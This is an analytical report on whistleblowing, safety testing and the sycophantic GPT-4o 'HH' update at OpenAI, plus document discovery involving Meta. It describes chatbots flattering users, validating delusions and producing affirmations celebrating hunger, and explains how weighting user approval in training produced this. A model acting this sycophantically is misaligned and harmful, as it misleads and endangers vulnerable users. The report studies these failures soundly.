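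The documents that Vox obtained cast doubt on both statements. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day rule, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

The signatures are strong evidence that Altman should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, but weaker evidence that he did know, because chief executives sign many long documents that other people have drafted. The evidence that Kwon knew is stronger, because the letter with his name on it stated the condition plainly.

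On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the old ones, except where the promise had been mutual. It said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. It wrote to former staff the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of them.

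Outsiders had no good way to check how many former employees had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay on a discussion forum, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release and inferred that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. That inference is uncertain, because people who are free to speak may prefer not to. OpenAI also did not promise that it would never exclude critics from tender offers. Its spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

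### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed by name, while four current and two other former employees of the company signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

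The signatories argued that AI companies have information outsiders lack about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could disclose it, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from taking a concern to anyone except the company that might be ignoring it. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

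Suppose a tester finds that a new chatbot encourages a user's delusions. However serious the danger, the tester may be unable to name any law that the company has broken, whereas an accountant who reports that her employer is lying to investors is reporting a crime. The signatories did not use this example. The risks they listed ranged from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to human extinction.

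They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through money they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
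4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the hardest for a company to accept, because it might fear that anyone who loses an internal argument will go to the press. To address that worry, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous channel, once an adequate one exists. They did not say who would judge whether a process had failed. A company could also invoke the exception for trade secrets by arguing that it covers unpublished test results, which warnings often depend on.

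OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Held also pointed to existing ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. These channels address part of the second request, but the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. Google DeepMind made no public comment and did not respond to TIME.

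The newsletter Platformer wrote that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, and suggested that the secrecy agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were holding back or had little more to report. The letter is good evidence that some staff felt unable to speak, but it does not identify a particular warning that a company ignored.

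### The complaint to the securities regulator

Whatever their contracts said, staff already had a right to report possible breaches of securities law to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone from impeding such reports. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, and a letter of 1 July to its chairman, Gary Gensler, urged the agency to act.

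Senator Chuck Grassley's office released the letter. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Grassley as saying that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up and to be paid for doing so. The SEC can give whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, so a contract that makes an employee give up that money weakens the incentive to report.

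On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for a reply by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. The last question matters because employees who must ask permission to contact a regulator reveal that they intend to do so.

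The outcome of the complaint is unclear. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said in July that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has since been made public. This does not clear the company, because the SEC generally investigates in private and does not have to announce that it has dropped a case.

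The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against others. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. An agreement can therefore break the rule without forbidding reports outright.

Even strict enforcement would do little to protect someone who reported concerns about users' mental health, because the rule covers reports of possible securities violations. A warning that ChatGPT was making people dependent on it would qualify only if it also concerned something like misleading investors about that risk.

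### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal and Jan Leike's resignation

Staff who raised concerns only inside the company could not be sure their jobs were safe either. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had written a memo arguing that its security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In a podcast interview summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the human resources department gave him a formal warning after he took his concerns to the board. He also said that when OpenAI fired him, it made "very explicit" that the memo was a major reason, according to remarks quoted by NDTV.

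OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, and he denied that it contained sensitive information. He believed politics had played a part. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi noted that Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman in November 2023, but cautioned that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story.

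OpenAI responded in July through its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois, who said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

The two accounts conflict on the motive, but each could be partly right. Employers commonly dismiss people for sharing internal documents with outsiders, and they may enforce that rule more strictly against someone who has already annoyed management. Without the dismissal papers or sworn testimony, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Colleagues who believed Aschenbrenner's version had reason to hesitate before writing to the board, even though his memo was about theft, not chatbot users.

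Two higher-ranking employees, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then resigned in May 2024. They had together led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. Sutskever expressed confidence in the company in his farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but a few days later explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

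Leike wrote under his own name and had seen the company's priorities firsthand. But he described a general culture, and the team's work concerned future systems more than ChatGPT's effects on its existing users. OpenAI moved the team's members to other parts of the company. Kokotajlo estimated that by August nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

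### One week to test GPT-4o

Leike resigned within days of the launch of GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update would embarrass OpenAI. The company presented it on 13 May 2024 and showed it holding conversations in a lifelike voice. In July, a Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, described how OpenAI had tested the model.

Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by company leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the model before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, many of whom expected the model to pass but disliked the company treating the procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, who had resigned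 in February, separately described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

OpenAI's answer was more detailed than most. Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them. Expecting a tight schedule, the team had done dry runs, arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, and warned the internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

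The fallback counts in the company's favour, because a bad result could have changed which model users received even though the date was fixed. But it would have helped only if a week was long enough to produce a bad result and for the advisory group to recognise it. The same team member admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach, and Held said the company would allow more time in future. Both sides therefore agree that the launch date put pressure on the review, but disagree about whether the review suffered.

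### What the tests could and could not find

OpenAI had designed this testing to catch catastrophes, which it defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published in August, lists the four categories. Under its rules, OpenAI could release a model only if every score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place.

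| Category | What testers examined | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat | Too little help to reach the medium threshold | Low |
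| Persuasion | Whether its articles and chatbots moved political opinions more than professional writers' articles did | Not overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons | Medium (borderline) |
| Autonomy | Whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without help | No complete success in 100 trials | Low |

None of these tests measured whether GPT-4o flattered people or went along with their delusions. The persuasion test came closest, but it measured changes in survey participants' political opinions, which reveals little about someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months. A longer testing period would have made the same tests more thorough, but they still would not have assessed users' mental health. The episode is evidence that a launch date could limit the time for a safety review and that staff objections did not delay the launch, but not that anyone warned OpenAI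 beforehand that GPT-4o would harm users psychologically.

OpenAI also looked at risks short of catastrophe. More than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, covering subjects such as self-harm and the risk that users would treat the model as human. They also got it to produce conspiracy theories, and some worried that these would be more persuasive when spoken, especially with emotion.

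During early testing, OpenAI also noticed people speaking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." The company thought such remarks seemed benign but should be studied over longer periods. It wrote that people might form social relationships with the AI and feel less need for human company, which could benefit lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembered details about its users could create "over-reliance and dependence".

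The testing began before the May launch and continued after it, and OpenAI did not say when it heard these remarks, so they do not show that it knew about the attachment when it released the model. By 8 August 2024, it had published a document recording emotional dependence as a possible effect of its own product. OpenAI said it intended to study the matter further.

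## Autumn 2024 to May 2025: The usage study and the sycophantic update

In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers began working with a human-computer interaction team at the MIT Media Lab to study how attached users were becoming to ChatGPT. The chatbot's lifelike new voice prompted the study. Outside testers who tried the voice early thanked the chatbot more often and, when the testing ended, told it "I'll miss you", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The study's findings appeared online in March 2025, about a month before OpenAI released an update that flattered users and had to be withdrawn.

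### Emotional conversations among real users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 questions, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name or the user had looked for emotional support, and had a language model answer them for each conversation. The model sometimes gets the answers wrong, so the researchers used them to describe broad patterns rather than judge individual chats.

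The researchers compared "power users" of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with a random sample of people who used it. Power users had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode on at least one day. A short survey in mid-November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users, and the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group called it a friend. Some of the heaviest voice users may never have seen the survey, because it appeared on the website and advanced voice mode was at first available only on phones.

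The researchers learned more from the conversations than from the survey. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most of these users stayed level or became less emotional with the chatbot, while a small group became more emotional. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in those people's lives had caused the increase.

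### The month-long trial

To get closer to cause and effect, the two teams ran an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They recruited 2,539 people, gave each a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and required them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished each received $100.

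The researchers randomly gave each person one of three ways to talk to the chatbot: text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging, more expressive voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

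Questionnaires measured four outcomes. The last column of the table shows whether each score rose or fell with daily time spent on ChatGPT. It also gives the coefficient from the researchers' statistical model, which reflects how steeply the score changed.

| Outcome | Scale | Average early in the study | Among people who used ChatGPT more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | Higher (0.03) |
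| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | Lower (−0.05) |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | Higher (0.10) |
| Problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | Higher (0.04) |

All four links were far too consistent to be chance, but they were modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in use accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that change. Most participants stayed close to the required minimum. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

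The effects of voice mode varied with how long people used it, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it made no difference. Among people who talked for equally long, those who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The advantage faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Comparing people who talked for equally long also leaves out any harm a voice does by making people talk for longer. Participants with the engaging voice chatted for 6.16 minutes a day on average, against 4.35 minutes for text.

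Most participants already knew the text version of ChatGPT, which was also more emotionally supportive than the two voice versions. Software classed 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

### Why the link with heavy use does not prove cause

The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so part of the link may come from isolation leading to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for everyone's starting scores, which accounts for differences measured at the start but not for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth.

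The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month, but holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues listed the missing comparison group among the things they would do differently. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

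The trial also did not test sycophancy. It did not compare a flattering model with a candid one, and none of the four questionnaires asked about delusions. But Phang and colleagues mentioned sycophancy in their introduction as one way for a model to "exploit human social cues" to earn better ratings from users. At least some people at OpenAI therefore understood that spring how training on users' approval could go wrong.

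### The break reminder

The study gave the safety researchers the idea that ChatGPT could suggest a break to people in very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues had criticised the study for its small size and unrigorous design. The idea was shelved and taken up again only months later, after reports of how severely ChatGPT had affected some users.

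The critics were partly right that the sample was too small. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and at that rate a group of 981 would include, on average, fewer than one person with those signs. But 981 people is a reasonable sample for studying averages. The analysis of real conversations also found that emotional use was concentrated among the heaviest users. The complaint about the study's design was fair if the question was whether heavy use causes harm.

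OpenAI did not need strong proof to try a break reminder, because users could ignore it and the company could drop it if it proved useless. OpenAI could have shown the reminder to a random half of its heavy users, which would have been a better test than the trial of whether time on ChatGPT matters. A reminder that worked would have reduced use, and the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. No one has said publicly that this was why the idea lapsed.

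OpenAI eventually added break reminders. When eight states sued the company in October 2026 over harm to users, it listed the reminders among its existing safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### The emails that reached Sam Altman

In March 2025, the month the study appeared, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had put this "on our radar" as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

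Kwon said this on the record and it does not flatter the company, so it is good evidence of what its leaders knew before the April update. They knew that ChatGPT was having a strange effect on some people, but not necessarily that any of those people were ill, because an enthusiast and someone in a manic episode might send a chief executive much the same email. A psychiatrist might have seen more in the emails, since one of Østergaard's imagined patients had a similar sense of revelation.

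It is unclear how many emails arrived, what Altman's colleagues found, or whether anyone told the staff preparing the next version of ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI chose the April update

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw that version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve GPT-4o at science, coding and less definable qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and the company A/B tested these on some of its users. A candidate that staff called HH stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The more frequent use counted in HH's favour, even though the MIT trial had just linked heavier use with greater dependence.

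HH then had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025) later reported that the team had roughly 14 researchers. One member said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

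The team's view was consistent with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. As Fortune pointed out that week, the document already stated that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them".

OpenAI launched HH anyway. In its 2 May account, the company said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it. The release began on 24 April and was complete the next day, when Altman announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

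By describing the decision this way, OpenAI acknowledged that whoever approved the launch knew about the testers' unease. Neither OpenAI's account nor the New York Times investigation names that person.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some expert testers had been more concerned about the change in tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with what the three employees told the newspaper. They said the team that did this testing had already identified the problem as sycophancy and opened a channel to discuss it.

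Both statements could be literally true. A team might discuss sycophancy internally but mention only tone in its report, and OpenAI may have used "flagged" to mean a formal entry in the launch review. But OpenAI's wording suggests that the testers had a vague feeling they could not explain. Complaints about extravagant praise and an eagerness to prolong the conversation are specific, and they describe sycophancy even if no one uses the word.

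The employees are anonymous, which weakens their account, but three of them agree, and OpenAI's admission that testers sensed something wrong is consistent with what they said. The Slack messages would be better evidence than either version. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI could seek them in discovery to learn who belonged to the channel, whether anyone with authority over the launch read it, and whether anyone mentioned users' mental health. So far, the team is known to have complained that HH was sycophantic, but nobody has reported a warning that it would worsen someone's psychosis.

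The distinction could affect what a court awards. To win punitive damages, plaintiffs need to prove that managers knew of probable danger, and a complaint about fawning is weak evidence of that. For ordinary compensation, California treats a company as knowing what its staff should have passed on, so plaintiffs could try to combine what different groups at OpenAI knew. Safety researchers had linked heavy use with dependence, executives had read the emails, and the Model Behavior team had noticed the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest that OpenAI began to connect this information only after the update had failed.

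### The withdrawal of HH and the return of GG

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's responses included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which took the example from Bloomberg.

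By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, released in late March, was called GG. OpenAI told the public that it gave "more balanced" responses, though Altman had complained on X that the latest two or so updates, including GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier version, but GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

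Returning to GG was reasonable as an emergency measure, since GG was less sycophantic than HH and ready to use, but it is harder to defend as a longer-term arrangement. At the launch of HH, OpenAI could say that its tests looked good and that its testers had only a feeling. By the time it went back to GG, its chief executive had already called that version sycophantic in public, and within days the company wrote that such behaviour could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, with possible consequences for mental health. The return to GG is therefore better evidence than the launch of HH that OpenAI recognised a risk and accepted it in exchange for something else.

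HH was also available for less than a week, so it can explain only a few of the harms that people later attributed to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with it in March and killed himself in April. The newspaper did not trace each case to a version of the model, but it described ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

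### How user ratings tipped the training

On the Monday after the release, the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco and reviewed what had gone into HH. They concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI likewise blamed an excessive focus on "short-term feedback" in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

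In a more detailed account on 2 May, OpenAI said that HH combined an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply earns 0.8 from the primary signal but only 0.4 from user ratings, because people dislike bad news. A flattering reply earns 0.6 from the primary signal and 0.9 from users. If user ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

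Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.2, so *w* is about 0.29.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Which one training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.645 | Candid |
| 28% | 0.688 | 0.684 | Candid, barely |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |
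| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattering |

Two teams might each make a change that adds 15 percentage points to the weight of user approval. Each team tests its change alone and finds that the candid reply still scores well above the flattering one. When the company combines the changes, the weight reaches 30% and the flattering reply scores higher. Neither team's own test could reveal the problem, and nobody has decided that the chatbot should flatter people. Even a narrow lead is enough to make the chatbot more flattering, because training repeatedly favors the higher-scoring reply.

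The actual training used more signals than this, and OpenAI has not published their weights. Along with thumbs ratings, users' choices between replies also shaped GPT-4o. The blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day. OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of those choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People involved in the training said that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on LUPO showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. If they are right, the method mostly made the model more likeable.

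### Why the A/B test missed the danger

An A/B test is good at detecting small changes in things most users do, such as rating a reply or coming back the next day, but poor at detecting a change in something that happens to fewer than one user in a thousand.

Suppose 0.07% of people who use the old version have a mental health crisis in a given week, and the new version raises the figure to 0.10%. The 0.07% is OpenAI's later estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, and the 0.10% is invented. With 10,000 people in each group, the company would expect 7 cases with the old version and 10 with the new one. An analyst could not conclude anything from that difference, because two groups using the same version would differ by three or more cases about half the time.

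The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two crisis rates, 0.0007 and 0.0010. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test therefore needs about 148,000 people in each group.

Once everyone has the new version, the same increase would mean 150,000 more people in crisis among the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and 240,000 more among the 800 million who used it each week by that autumn.

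OpenAI had enough users to run a test of that size, since two groups of 148,000 would together have been about 0.06% of its weekly users. But a larger test would have made no difference unless someone counted the crises, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It was counting ratings, preferences and visits. A user who believes that ChatGPT is revealing the secrets of the universe may well give it a thumbs-up and return the next morning, and would therefore have looked satisfied in the A/B test.

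Phang and colleagues at OpenAI had warned that platform-wide averages or samples might not reveal the effects of emotional use, which they said would probably affect only a few people. They urged companies to study their heaviest users instead.

Testers could also have looked for the problem more easily by posing as the rare users at risk instead of waiting for them to turn up. The person who posed as someone with an eating disorder got a dangerous answer from HH with a single request. Scoring a few hundred invented conversations of that kind before launch could have revealed more about the risk than ratings from thousands of contented users. OpenAI had started work on tests for sycophancy but had not finished them, and it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

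The share of users who are vulnerable is disputed. Altman has written that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. In a December 2025 letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, state attorneys general said that sycophantic and delusional replies had also harmed people with no prior vulnerability.

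### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of every launch review and to give more weight to the judgement of hands-on testers. It said it would let volunteers try some updates first, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also promised to let users choose among several personalities and to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

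GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT lab that had worked on the trial also found a significant improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Users can now choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

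There is less evidence about whether a worried tester can now stop a launch than about whether the model has improved. In August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to a memo that TechCrunch saw. The team's founder, Joanne Jang, left it to start another project at the company. The move may have given the team more influence, because its members now work alongside the people who set the reward signals, but they also now report to the head of the group whose models they are supposed to criticise.

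The pressure to please users returned within months. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation in a "code red" memo, Newsday reported. According to the Wall Street Journal passage that ziyunli quotes, the memo also referred to user signals like those that had shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which a year-end target for daily use does not measure. Neither memo proves that OpenAI broke this promise, however, since a company can train on users' preferences and still test for sycophancy.

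OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying customers until February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, while The Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. Some were deeply attached to it and complained that the newer models discouraged the relationships they had formed. People briefed on the decision to retire the model told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that it was partly because the company found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. That account is second-hand, but it suggests that the process changes of May 2025 had not made the model safe enough for OpenAI to keep.

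Later in 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Staff who want to delay a model on safety grounds now report to the same person as the researchers who build it.

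## Documents from Meta, Character.AI and Google, 2025–2026

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from interviews and the company's own explanations. The evidence about Meta is firmer, because reporters obtained its written rules for chatbots in 2025 and a state lawsuit forced it to hand over staff emails. Character.AI and Google settled the best-known case against them before trial, so the public has seen much less of their internal correspondence.

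### How internal documents become public

A leak is the quickest way for internal company documents to become public. Someone passes a document to a reporter, who asks the company whether it is genuine. No judge has to approve the release, but readers see only what the source shared and the reporter published.

A lawsuit takes longer than a leak but can reach files that nobody would have leaked. During discovery, a judge settles disputes about which documents are relevant and how much searching is reasonable. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the design of Facebook and Instagram. When the state later asked for records about Meta's chatbots, the company objected that chatbots were outside the scope of the case and that producing the records so close to trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025)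 reported that the state won at a hearing on 7 November 2025. The most revealing emails about Meta's chatbots might have stayed private if the state had lost.

Companies that hand over documents in a lawsuit usually ask the court for a protective order, which lets the opposing lawyers use confidential files in the case but not publish them. Lawyers who quote such a file in a court document black out the passage or file it under seal. The material becomes public if the company drops its objection, if a judge decides that the public's interest in court records outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, or if a lawyer presents it in open court. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) reports an early example from January 2024, when newly unredacted passages of the complaint in the New Mexico case described Meta's "historical reluctance" to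 keep children safe on its platforms. Even an unsealed complaint contains only the passages that the plaintiff's lawyers chose to quote.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from discovery if their purpose was legal advice. The privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email about a worrying test result does not make the result secret. But opponents cannot easily challenge a claim of privilege over a document they have not read, and a judge may have to examine it in private. Privilege can fail, for instance if a client used a lawyer's advice to commit fraud. A week into the New Mexico trial, the judge ordered Meta to turn over an internal document that had been privileged (Hughes, 2026, *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case*).

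Lawyers can also affect what evidence exists for discovery. The state wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's legal team had interfered with internal research on young users' safety. Meta would not consent to the subpoena and said his testimony was irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. If a lawyer persuades a team not to run a study, there will be no results to discover, and the company may look as if it had no reason to worry.

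A settlement usually ends the process. The parties can keep the terms private, and files under a protective order generally stay confidential. A grieving family has good reasons to accept a settlement, since it guarantees compensation and spares them a trial. But the public doesn't hear the emails read in court, and no jury decides what the company knew.

### Meta's written rules for chatbots

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and that some chatbots played underage characters. It also reported that employees had raised concerns internally, including one who wrote that the chatbots would break their own rules within a few prompts even when the user claimed to be 13. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured, but the employee's note described the same weakness.

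Reuters published a fuller account in August, based on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. These details come from the Reuters investigation as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

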